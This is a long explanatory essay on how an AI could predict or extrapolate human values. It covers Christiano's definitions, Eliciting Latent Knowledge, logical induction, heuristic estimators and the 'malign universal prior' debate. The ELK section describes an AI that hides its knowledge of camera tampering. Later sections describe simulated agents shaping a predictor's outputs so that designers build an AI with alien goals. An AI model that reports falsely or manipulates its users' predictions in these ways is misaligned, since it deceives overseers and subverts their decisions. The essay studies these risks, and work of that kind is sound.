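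The participants then separated two kinds of influence. The AI is supposed to influence the final number, but not the people deciding how to calculate it. One participant suspected that Christiano saw this separation as a safety rule that the simulated people could relax once they understood enough theory to reason about the AI safely. On that reading, Maria could write her scoring rule first and simulate the AI afterwards. That would block the threat in the example as long as she ignored the AI while writing the rule, but to write a useful rule she might need to know something about the AI's abilities.

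### The 2021 revision

Christiano returned to the definition nine years later in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and colleagues, 2021), which studies how to get an AI to report what it knows. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief tampers with the cameras, they may still show the diamond after it is gone. The AI may know this, but training could teach it to answer as a person watching the cameras would. The paper concentrates on a narrow version of the problem, in which the AI has to answer honestly only in straightforward cases like this one.

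Its new definition of utility replaces the simulated person with a chain of real ones. Maria can't judge today whether the world of 2060 will be good, but she can name someone she would trust to judge a little more than she can, perhaps herself a year from now, if the AI has kept her safe. That later Maria then picks someone, and after many steps the delegates understand enough to judge the distant future. The AI predicts their judgments and chooses its actions accordingly.

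A critic who had questioned the 2012 version asked Christiano about the change, and he gave two reasons. The main one was the critic's objection that an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. The new version instead relies on easy predictions about people and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make. The lesser reason was that the simulated person lived in conditions so unlike ours that she might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

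The revision removes the search for the shortest program that matches Maria, and so removes the prior that the AI had no reason to correct. It also replaces most of the guessing about a huge calculation with ordinary prediction. The AI's own prior still matters, because the AI must predict people who don't exist yet. The critic pointed out that the chain might lead to people in very improbable futures, whom the AI would never have needed to understand in order to gain power. Christiano responded by proposing to delegate only to people very similar to those who will actually exist.

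The critic also asked how delegates busy with their own lives could give a useful opinion about the present. Christiano wanted to ask them only about their own future. Suppose a plan would leave the AI too weak in 2060 to cure a disease. The delegates would ask for a cure, and the AI, foreseeing that it could not provide one, would choose another plan today. The delegates would never have to judge the original plan or know that anyone was testing it.

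This works less well if they do realize that something went wrong. By 2060 Maria may have grandchildren who exist only in that future. If she reports that the AI made a serious mistake in 2030, the AI will avoid the mistake, and her grandchildren will never be born. So she has a strong reason to say that all is well. Christiano acknowledged the problem but did not know how to handle it.

According to a reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of the plans of Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), ARC's work is no substitute for people deciding how to reflect and what to value. The reply adds that people should choose when and how AI takes part, without competition forcing the decision on them. Christiano's 2012 definition instead left all of that reflection to a hypothetical person.

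The new version still needs the AI to predict honestly. Christiano, Cotra and colleagues suggested training many different reporting systems on top of the same AI and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They thought this might work in simple cases, but expected it to fail for large enough models that had learned to run their own searches.

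## Estimating a conclusion nobody can compute

Suppose an AI has to decide whether to help close the world's livestock farms, and its decision depends on whether Maria and a few thousand other people would endorse closing them after a thousand years of ideal reflection. If the designers have defined the reflection precisely, as Christiano tried to do in 2012 with a simulated person, the answer is a logical fact that the definition already determines. But the AI can't run the calculation, so it has to act on a probability.

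### Why ordinary probability theory fails

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI, 2016) gives the most developed account of such probabilities. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. The paper starts from the problem that an ordinary Bayesian reasoner is already certain of every logical truth.

This certainty follows from the law of probability that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose the reflection ends with these people endorsing the closures. Then the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of the reflection together imply X, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms and the definition must also be certain of X, however much calculation it takes to derive. If the reflection ends the other way, X must have probability zero by the same law, so the AI could not answer 70% in either case.

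Applying the law only after someone has proved that A implies B is an incomplete fix because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it doesn't tell us what probability to assign before the proof.

Faster computers would not solve the problem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers probability functions that assign probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. If a formula of arithmetic could define such a function, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do that. So no program can compute such a function either. The most natural way to relax the requirement relies on what is provable instead of what is true. A formula can define the resulting probabilities, but a program still can't compute them.

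Logical induction avoids this result by requiring probabilities to become consistent only in the limit, as the number of days goes to infinity. A program can compute each day's probabilities, but they may contradict one another.

### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Every sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A slow "deductive process" publishes more proved theorems each day.

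The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader takes the prices so far and computes how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It has to be efficient, meaning its computing time can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

While some sentences remain unsettled, a trader's shares could turn out to be worth various amounts. Let W be a world, an assignment of true or false to every sentence that fits what the deductive process has published by day n. If Tᵢ is the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, the trader's net worth in that world is

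W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ).

A trader exploits the market if this number, taken over all days and all worlds still possible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound, so the trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose whatever it has spent. After that, every new share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep that price.

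A trader can also make money without any opinion about Maria. If X costs 45 cents and "not X" costs 35 cents, one share of each costs 80 cents and the pair pays $1 whatever she concludes. Trades like this push the two prices toward a total of $1.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Each day the algorithm adds another trader from a list of all efficient traders. It limits every trader to a budget, gives traders later in the list less weight, and combines their orders into those of a single trader. Then it searches for prices at which the combined trader's order on day n would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. These daily amounts add up to no more than $1, so the combined trader can't exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

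With only two traders and one sentence, the search is easy. Suppose that at price p the first trader orders 0.9 − p shares and the second orders 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. If the first has twice the weight, the combined order is 2(0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 2.1 − 3p shares. This is zero at 70 cents, so the algorithm sets that price. If the second trader later lost its budget on bad bets, the price would rise to 90 cents.

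Suitable prices always exist because the rules require traders to respond smoothly to changes in price. If a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. Without this rule, no price would be suitable for the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today." A trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents, sell it at any other price, and be right every time.

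### A far digit of pi

Suppose that every day the market has to price the claim that a particular digit of pi is a 7, and that each of these digits is so far out that computing it will take years. Suppose also that a tenth of them are 7s, and that no efficient method can pick out a group of them in which 7s are more or less common.

If the price kept coming back to 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time, receiving 15 cents and paying out $1 on one share in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents. It could limit its risk by waiting for the deductive process to settle earlier digits before selling more. If the price kept coming back to 6 cents, another trader could buy and make an average of 4 cents. Either trader would exploit the market, so the prices of later and later digits must approach 10 cents. When the deductive process finally computes a digit, the price of that claim moves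 to $1 or zero.

The algorithm learns on its own that one digit in ten is a 7, because traders who bet on that figure make money as the deductive process works out earlier digits.

### What the theorems guarantee

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of a sentence went below 40 cents and above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, every provable sentence costs $1, every disprovable one costs $0, and the prices of the others obey the laws of probability.

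Convergence alone isn't very useful, since an algorithm could achieve much of it by waiting for proofs. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. A logical inductor will eventually give a high probability to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if the program wouldn't finish running on that input until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved conjectures after verifying enough earlier ones. The theorem doesn't limit how many days pass before the learning starts.

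Calibration theorems also show that if a logical inductor assigns about 80% to infinitely many claims in a series, and the fraction of those claims that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. But the fraction may never converge. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit makes every claim in a block true or every claim false. The right probability for each claim is 50%, but after any large block the fraction of claims so far that are true is far from 50%. If a logical inductor is given each answer before it has to make the next prediction, it avoids lasting bias even in cases like this.

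Moral conclusions may well be correlated. If Maria decided that a chicken's pain matters as much as her own, she would probably change her mind about hundreds of other questions too. An AI could therefore assign a sensible probability to each of her answers and still be wrong about nearly all of them at once.

Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs. An inductor's current probability for X approaches the average probability it expects to assign later. If it supposes that its later probability will be above 95%, its current probability for X, given that supposition, is at least about 95%. An AI like this would have reason to postpone an irreversible decision while it thought further, although its trust in the later estimate is not evidence that the estimate will be accurate.

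The main exception is a claim that depends on the estimate itself. Maria might work out the AI's forecast during her reflection and resolve to endorse a proposal only if the AI had given it less than 80%. Over a long series of such cases, a logical inductor's probabilities would approach 80%, so closely that no efficient trader could predict whether the next one would be above or below 80%.

### Testing the theorems on a thousand years

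These theorems describe what happens over infinitely many days, but the AI has to decide about the farms on one particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. If the AI had to decide by day 10,000, it could give X a probability of zero on every day until then and still meet the criterion, though their own algorithm wouldn't necessarily do this.

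Designers can't, in general, calculate how long to wait before trusting the prices. If a program could calculate when the price of any provable sentence would come within a given distance of $1 and stay there, it could be used to determine which sentences are provable, and no program can do that.

The lack of an answer causes a separate problem. Suppose shares of X cost 30 cents, and one trader has somehow discovered that Maria and the others would endorse the closures. It could buy a share every day, but each purchase would lose 30 cents in any world where X is false, and the possible losses keep growing until the deductive process rules those worlds out. To limit its risk, the trader has to stop buying, even though it is right. Other traders can still make the price of X consistent with the prices of related claims, but all of those prices could still be wrong.

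In the mathematical ideal, the deductive process would eventually finish the thousand-year calculation and pay the trader. An actual AI would have to act long before then. Some questions about reflection might never be settled even in the ideal. For example, it might be impossible to prove or disprove that Maria would never abandon her view, however long she thought. A logical inductor's probability for that claim would then stay below 100% even in the limit. If the claim is true, though, the inductor comes to assign a low probability to her changing her mind within any particular length of time that a program can calculate.

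The Bayesian AI that gave Maria's change of heart a probability of zero could never raise it, whatever it saw. A logical inductor can give X a probability of zero today and still raise it tomorrow, and the probability can't settle at zero unless X is disprovable. However, the theorems don't guarantee that this correction will come before the AI acts.

### Training on short reflections

An AI could get some feedback by predicting reflections that do end. It could ask people to think about a question for a week, with good information and no rush, and forecast each person's conclusion. Each result could arrive before the next forecast, the condition under which a logical inductor avoids lasting bias. After enough rounds, the AI might become very good at predicting what people conclude after a week of thought.

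A thousand years is about 52,000 weeks, so the AI would also have to assume how changes of mind accumulate over that time. Suppose that each year 0.5% of the people who reject farm closures come to endorse them, and 0.5% of those who endorse them come to reject them. After a thousand years, about half would endorse the closures, whatever the share at the start. If only 0.125% of the endorsers changed their minds each year, about 80% would endorse them. To tell these two cases apart, a study that followed 1,000 endorsers for a year would have to distinguish five changes of mind from about one.

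Larger studies could measure these rates more precisely, but they couldn't show that the rates stay the same for a thousand years. By year 400 Maria would be considering arguments that nobody has thought of yet, among people who had also changed. Christiano had a similar worry, and gave up his simulated person partly because her conditions were so unlike ours. The AI could test its assumption by using week-long reflections to predict year-long ones, and year-long ones to predict those lasting decades. This would catch some mistakes, such as overlooking a tendency for people to return to their original views after a few months, but it would not reveal a change that begins after the longest reflection anyone has observed.

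### Learning from decisions

An AI can't decide what to do from good probabilities alone. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to an agent that makes a series of decisions and sees a reward after each one. It begins with a choice between 0.6 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of pi in position 10^100 is a 1, and nothing if it is a 0. Most people would take the 0.6. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which is no help to an agent that can't calculate it.

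In their theory, the agent estimates the reward it will get each time. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tries its recommendations again and again, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of the promises by an ever-growing total.

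An agent that meets both conditions learns to value bets on distant binary digits of pi at 0.5, so it prefers a guaranteed payment to the bet only if the payment is above 0.5. It can also handle offers that depend on its own choice. Suppose one option pays a guaranteed 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the guaranteed payment and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its choice in advance and would then have a reason to choose the other option, which is a contradiction. The learning agent ends up taking the 0.5.

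Oesterheld and colleagues say that such an agent need not choose well at the start, and that no theory could tell people at what odds to bet on a particular mathematical conjecture. The farm decision is a single bet of this kind, and its reward would depend on a conclusion that nobody will see. If a hypothesis predicted that closing the farms would match what people would want on reflection, no reward would ever show whether the prediction was correct.

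The requirement to keep testing is also dangerous when a decision is irreversible, because the agent has to act on a hypothesis to test it. That is fine for small bets on pi, but an AI can't repeatedly abolish livestock farming to see what happens.

### Estimating from structure

Some researchers are trying to estimate the result of a calculation from its structure, without waiting for a long record of similar results. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies "heuristic estimators", which take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return an estimate. The arguments need not be proofs, and a later argument can overturn an earlier one. The estimator treats quantities as independent until an argument connects them. If 30% of people would come to endorse farm closures and 40% would come to endorse a ban on zoos, the default estimate is that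 12% would endorse both. An argument that both views rest on the same belief about animal pain would raise that figure.

Christiano and colleagues had no estimator that accepts the intuitively valid arguments of this kind without accepting spurious ones, and they presented finding one as their main open problem. The problem matters a great deal for value extrapolation, because clever but spurious arguments could lead an AI to almost any forecast of what Maria would conclude.

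*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a test that a good estimator should pass. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. The test is that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator that has seen only some of the arguments should give an estimate that equals, on average, the one it would reach with all of them. Logical inductors have a similar property, but they are guaranteed to come close to it only in the limit. The 2024 condition is stricter because it applies to every quantity and every set of arguments from the start.

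The Alignment Research Center has since turned to a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives its matching sampling principle: for any network design, there is a method that works from the network's structure and does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, calls the principle a conjecture.

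The Alignment Research Center's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a way to estimate a network's average output without running the network. It works for one simple kind of network, wide ones with random weights, and its estimates are more accurate than those from averaging the network's outputs over many random inputs. The method does not yet handle trained networks, a step the paper calls essential for practical use. The center eventually aims to estimate how often an AI would cause a catastrophe and to train the AI until the estimate is acceptably low.

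This is the most promising of these approaches for a question that never gets settled, because a structural estimate doesn't need a record of past answers. But nobody can run a thousand-year reflection even once, whereas researchers could check the 2026 result by running the networks many times. A method that merely did as well as sampling might therefore give the AI no information about the reflection. The principle also concerns averages over random networks, not an individual, non-random network like Maria's brain.

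### What AI-found proofs change

AI systems can now prove mathematical conjectures that people had been unable to settle. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, this would speed up the deductive process. More claims are settled each year, so traders with good methods are rewarded sooner, and an AI that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims can learn from many more results.

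People don't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a simple program can check every step. If the designers had defined Maria's reflection mathematically, an AI might prove what the simulated Maria would conclude without running the whole simulation. Nobody knows whether a proof short enough to find would exist. Such a proof also wouldn't show whether the simulation reasons as the real Maria would.

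A forecast about Maria herself has no steps that a program can check in this way, and nobody will see the outcome. The AI could give her its best argument for closing the farms and see whether she accepts it. But that would show only what she thinks after an afternoon of reflection, and she might still change her mind in year 600.

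## A universal prior used to predict a person's reflection

People could check a prediction about a single year of Maria's reflection, whereas nobody will ever see what she concludes in year 600. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a forum post about making prediction systems safe, describes a hypothetical in which a person sits in a sealed room, thinks for a year, and reports her conclusions. Suppose the person is Maria and the designers don't want to wait. They have an inductor, a program that predicts the next bits of a sequence from the earlier ones. They give it a recording from a sensor, from which it can infer that Maria's report comes next, and they act on its prediction. When the year is up, they give the inductor her actual report.

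This is a very easy version of value extrapolation because the person is real, the reflection is short, and any mistake is discovered after a year. The prediction could still go badly wrong if the inductor used the universal prior. The post calls that prior malign, meaning that much of its weight goes to hypotheses containing agents who shape the hypotheses' predictions to influence whoever uses the prior.

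### The formula and its guarantee

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964 as a general method of prediction. It needs a universal machine U, which is a computer that can run any program. The prior probability of a string of bits x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output on U begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to the end of one already in it, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then

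M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Suppose only three programs reproduce the recording so far, and Maria's answer is a single bit. A program of 1,000 bits predicts that she will endorse closing the farms. Two others, of 1,001 and 1,003 bits, predict that she won't. Their relative weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/8, so the inductor gives a probability of 1/1.625, or about 62%, that she will endorse the closures.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program 20 bits shorter than another gets 2^20, or about a million, times the weight. A program drops out of the sum as soon as it outputs a wrong bit. But two programs that have both matched the recording so far keep the same ratio of weights, however long the recording is.

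If a program of k bits outputs the true sequence, the probabilities that the inductor gives to the wrong bits add up to no more than about k ln 2, or 0.69k, over the whole infinite sequence. With k = 1,000, the total stays below 700. The bound holds because the program contributes 2^(−k) to M at every step, so the probabilities given to the correct bits multiply to at least 2^(−k). Solomonoff proved a similar bound on squared errors for sequences that are partly random.

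In the sealed-room case, though, k has to cover everything the sensor records as well as Maria's answer. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of sorting black-and-white films from color ones. The sorting rule should be easy to learn, but the usual bound also depends on how hard it is to describe the films. If the shortest program for the recording and the answer were 8 million bits long, the guarantee would allow errors adding up to about 5.5 million. The designers care about a few bits at the end, and the guarantee would still hold if the inductor got all of them wrong.

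The guarantee also doesn't carry over to selected bits of a sequence that no program generates. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the errors on the repeated bits can add up to infinity, even though the errors approach zero. An inductor could therefore become certain that the pattern will eventually break, while assigning a lower and lower probability to a break at the next repeated bit. They add that the sequences with this effect are extremely special. They also proved that the sum stays finite if each error is raised to any fixed power above 1, but their bound on that sum grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern.

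### The choice of machine and the missing algorithm

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Universal machines can imitate one another, which limits how far their priors can differ. If U needs 200 extra bits to imitate a machine V, then U gives every string at least 2^(−200) times the probability that V gives it. But there is no general limit on the number of extra bits, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough machine can make the error bound as large as you like. Designers could pick a machine on which the shortest program that fits the recording ends with Maria endorsing the closures, or another on which it ends with her rejecting them, and they could not use the recording to determine which machine was better.

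No computer can run the exact prior on any of these machines. Sterkenburg (2026) explains this in *Solomonoff induction* with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program could eventually learn to predict every sequence that a program can generate. Someone could then write another program that runs the predictor at each step and outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 50%. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, even though a program generates it.

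A computer can approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is. It has to stop somewhere to make a prediction, and Sterkenburg points out that a predictor with a computable stopping rule is no longer guaranteed to learn every computable pattern.

He also questions whether the preference for short programs explains why the prior predicts well. The proof requires only that the prior give some weight to every hypothesis, and many other weightings do that. But the malign prior argument depends on exact differences in program length. So an inductor could satisfy the guarantee even if there were no good reason to treat a 20-bit difference as odds of a million to one.

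### Christiano's argument

In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior would give very strange predictions if anyone used it for an important decision. Mark Xu retold and extended the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The prior penalizes long programs but not slow ones, so a very short program can run an entire universe. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbors are on. People who compete to write short code have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language.

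If a program like this runs long enough, life might evolve in it, become intelligent and spread. These agents might discover that the physics of their universe is simple. They would then know that some short programs contain them and that their actions could affect those programs' output.

Such a program also needs a rule for reading its output bits from its universe, such as "report the state of this cell every million steps". The agents can't see which rule the program uses, but they can work out which rules are short and take control of the places those rules would read. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and reports every hour, starting in 2100, whether there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon. People could control its output by putting iron there or removing it.

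The agents then look for civilizations that use the universal prior to make important decisions, and work out what those civilizations' sensors record. They might find the designers outside Maria's room. They send an accurate copy of the designers' recording through the places they control, so their program still fits the data while others are ruled out. When the recording reaches Maria's answer, they send an answer that suits them. Instead of her conclusions, the designers might read instructions for building an AI that shares the agents' goals.

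The agents' program would noticeably affect the predictions only if it were about as short as any program that predicts the data without their interference. One such program might simulate our universe and pick out the designers' sensor. The laws of physics may be simple, but specifying one sensor on one planet takes many bits. The agents have an advantage because they care only about sensors that inform important decisions. If one string of sensor data in a quadrillion is worth influencing, ignoring the others saves them log₂(10^15), or about 50 bits. This saving is known as the anthropic update. The universal prior can't include it, because the prior's formula contains nothing about who is using it or why.

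The table compares two programs, with invented lengths that include the 50-bit saving.

| Part of the program | Honest program | Program with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 300 bits | 200 bits |
| Rule for reading out bits | 400 bits | 130 bits |
| The agents' choice of this recording | none | 350 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 680 bits |

The program with agents is 20 bits shorter than the one that predicts Maria's real answer, so it gets about a million times the weight. The inductor therefore gives her real answer a probability of about one in a million. If the program with agents were 20 bits longer instead, the false answer would get that probability. Both programs match everything the sensor recorded before she answered, so a longer recording would not help.

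After a year, the designers feed in Maria's real answer and the inductor discards the agents' program. This corrects the error, but too late to change what the designers did in the meantime. Christiano's 2012 definition of an AI's goal would allow no such correction, because the AI would pursue the chosen program's output even if agents controlled it.

### Xu's estimates

Xu roughly estimated how many bytes the agents would need. He allowed about 6 bytes for the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that might give rise to intelligent life, and 2 for a rule that reads out bits. That makes 16 bytes, which he widened to a range of 10 to 1,000. He then guessed that the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, including that someone was using the prior, on what machine and for what purpose.

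These numbers are guesses, as Xu makes clear. Nobody knows whether any pattern in an 8-by-8 block of cells would lead to intelligent life. The comparison shows that agents would add very little to the total length, but not that their program would be shorter than an honest one, because every program that fits the observations has to account for the same million bytes. A difference of 20 bits, which is two and a half bytes out of a million, would make one program about a million times more likely than the other, and nobody can estimate the lengths that precisely.

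Xu also guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a machine that strongly favored a given group of agents, and that one decision in a thousand would be important enough to influence. By concentrating on those cases, the agents would save another 30 to 40 bits.

### Objections and replies

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then deviate without an extra instruction telling it when to deviate, which would make it longer than an honest program. The program only describes a universe, and the agents who evolve there decide to deviate, much as the rules of the Game of Life don't mention the patterns that appear when it runs. Their decision adds length only if it is unlikely. If they would make it one time in a thousand, it adds about 10 bits.

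Another objection is that the agents can't reach the places that simple rules would read. The simplest rules start at the beginning of time, before any agents exist, and some read a cell so often that nobody could change it fast enough. Christiano answers that the same problem applies to an honest program, because a rule for reading the designers' sensor can't start at the beginning of time either. Xu adds that the agents could work out their message in advance and send it later, or use the simplest channel they could control.

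A response to Christiano on the Alignment Forum argued that the agents couldn't deliberately control their output at all. On the machine it considers, programs write to an output tape that nothing in the simulated universe can detect. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely program writes a 0. The agents might infer from their continued existence that their output has matched the recording so far, but they would not know how. They would do best to carry on as they were, since a wrong bit could end their simulation.

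Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know which rule the program uses. They could arrange stars into patterns, run unusual high-energy experiments and build vast numbers of cameras, so that many different rules would pick up the same message. They would never find out whether any of it had worked. He thought very few short rules would happen to read an ordinary sensor on Earth, so a civilization trying to be read would have a large advantage over a sensor whose makers hadn't considered how such rules might read it.

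The response also proposed a harmless rival, a program that makes the anthropic update directly. It would find worlds where someone uses the prior for an important decision and reproduce their recordings, with no agents who might deviate later. In the discussion, one participant guessed how many bits each step would cost:

| Step | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 bits | 10 to 50 |
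| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 bits | 10 to 30 |
| The agents guess well about how to control the output | 40 bits | 18 to 150 |
| They decide to imitate such recordings | 15 bits | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 bits | 1 to 12 |
| Harmless program, in total | 30 bits | 18 to 100 |

The best guesses for the agents add up to 96 bits, which would make the harmless program 66 bits shorter and give it more than 10^19 times the weight. The reply was that some of these steps overlap, since agents who wanted to influence predictors would both imitate the recordings and deviate from them. Christiano also thought a program would need more bits to describe the prior than to describe a universe with agents in it. The ranges of the estimates are so wide that either side could be right.

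Influencing the prior would also take a lot of computing power, which the agents could otherwise use for things they value in their own universe. Xu replies that most of the computing power needed is a fixed amount, while the influence might extend to many universes, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. The agents could also use less computing power on average by deciding at random whether to try. A 1% chance of trying would add only about 7 bits to their program.

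If many groups of agents wanted different things, their influences might cancel out. Xu doubts this because a program's weight falls so fast with its length. A group whose program is 10 bits shorter than the next has about a thousand times the weight, so one group could dominate any given decision. Even 100 equally matched groups could avoid cancelling out if each tried to influence the decision with a probability of 1%, or if they bargained with one another. Cancellation would not help Maria much anyway. If half the weight went to agents who wanted the farms closed and half to agents who wanted them open, the prediction of 50% would have nothing to do with her.

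The blogger nostalgebraist, one of the critics in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate, pointed out that no program can compute the prior, so agents inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who does. They could study only civilizations that use some computable substitute. A practical substitute would probably favor fast programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe before it outputs anything is very slow. So the agents could influence the exact prior, whose users they can't study, but not a practical substitute.

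A defender replied that people often predict systems they couldn't run themselves. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the officials will trust without building a copy of the government. Agents might reason about a predictor in the same way. nostalgebraist answered that approximations can be unreliable when a system contains a model of itself, because a small error may change its behavior completely. The objection means that nobody can assume an argument about the exact prior applies to a practical predictor, though it doesn't show that such a predictor would be safe.

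### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025) he explains why he no longer considers it obviously flawed. He had assumed that the universal prior weighted hypotheses correctly, so if it gave serious weight to the idea that someone in another universe controlled its data, people should too, and calling this an attack would be wrong.

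Several researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat, changed his mind at a conference. They convinced him that the prior leaves out the well-known fact that any predictor is part of the universe it predicts. The prior's formula gives no extra weight to hypotheses in which a computer is running the predictor. It favors data from a robot's camera no more than data from inside a star or a random cloud of dust. An honest program therefore has to use bits to specify that the data come from a sensor that someone attached to a predictor.

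Wyeth calls the universe with the predictor Predictoria and the universe with the scheming agents Adversaria. Adversaria is interested only in decision makers, so it gets most of the information needed to locate the predictor for free. The argument then depends on whether Adversaria's laws of physics take more bits to describe than the predictor's location in Predictoria. Wyeth isn't sure, but he thinks the location can't take many more bits than the laws. Those laws give rise to intelligent life, so they make intelligence cheap to describe, and a description of intelligence makes the predictor easy to locate. (A related version of the argument counts the simulated copies of Predictoria that Adversaria might run.)

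The threat should fade in time. A program in which Adversaria intervenes has to specify when she does so, and fewer than 2^20 (about a million) moments have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. As these moments pass without an intervention, the ones that remain take more bits to describe, and the hypothesis loses weight. But Wyeth thinks that this could take many years and that the risk would stay higher around important decisions. The moment when the designers ask for Maria's answer might have a short description.

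He also lists conditions that Adversaria would have to meet. It would need simple laws that produced intelligent life without anyone writing intelligence into the program. Life would probably have to appear fairly early, because a late moment can take many bits to specify. (A round number like 10^100 can be specified in few bits, but a typical number with 100 digits takes about 332.) The inhabitants would need a great deal of computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They might also have to coordinate with rival universes that they could not fully simulate. Predictoria would have to be computable and preferably simple, and its inhabitants would have to be able to reason about Adversaria.

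Wyeth compares the argument to that of a person who infers a thinking creator because she finds it so unlikely that she is a thinking being and not a rock. She then tries to work out what the creator wants. Wyeth once thought this reasoning would fail under the universal prior because a creator adds complexity. He now thinks the prior would give it more weight than people do, because nothing in the prior makes data from inside a robot likely.

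Even so, he guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, because any real robot would use an approximation to which the argument might not apply. He also isn't sure that the question matters for alignment. But he gives no way to check a particular approximation before relying on it, and in the sealed-room case the designers would learn of a mistake only after acting on it.

A reviewer of Xu's post was more worried, and thought the problem could affect any powerful predictor that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Such a predictor has to explain why it sees this particular data, and a good explanation would be that agents chose it. Another reader replied that people don't let abstract arguments about other universes outweigh what is in front of them, and that an AI might learn concrete human goals in the same way.

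### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to penalize slow programs, as the speed prior does by dividing a program's weight by its running time. Doubling the running time then halves the weight, as adding a bit to the program does. A program that ran a universe for 10^120 steps would lose about 399 bits of weight, and so would an honest program that simulated the whole universe. A rough model of Maria and her room would lose far less, so it could end up with more weight than either.

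*Some problems with making induction benign* argues that this might not be enough. A fast program could contain a short method of reasoning that worked out what the aliens would probably send, without simulating them. A reader asked how it could do this, and the post has no detailed answer. Xu also mentions a possibility raised by the researcher Evan Hubinger, that a fast program could find and run other programs that are wasteful, which would leave room for agents with their own aims.

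A commenter on Wyeth's post preferred an inductor that considers only programs of a fixed length N that finish within a time T, and gives them all equal weight. A program that needs only k of the N bits appears in 2^(N−k) versions, which differ only in the bits it ignores, so simpler programs still get more total weight. A computer could run this inductor, given enough time, and it has an error bound much like the original one. The commenter would not put it in charge of the future, but thought it would work reasonably well.

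However, the bound does not exclude a well-timed error. A program could predict a million bits correctly and then get Maria's answer wrong, which is only one error when the bound might allow hundreds. Another commenter raised this objection and offered perhaps $400 for a good explanation of why the bounds would rule out such programs. A time limit would probably also exclude exact simulations of our universe, because they take far too long to run. The inductor would then have to rely on approximations, and some of the best might be efficient predictors with goals of their own.

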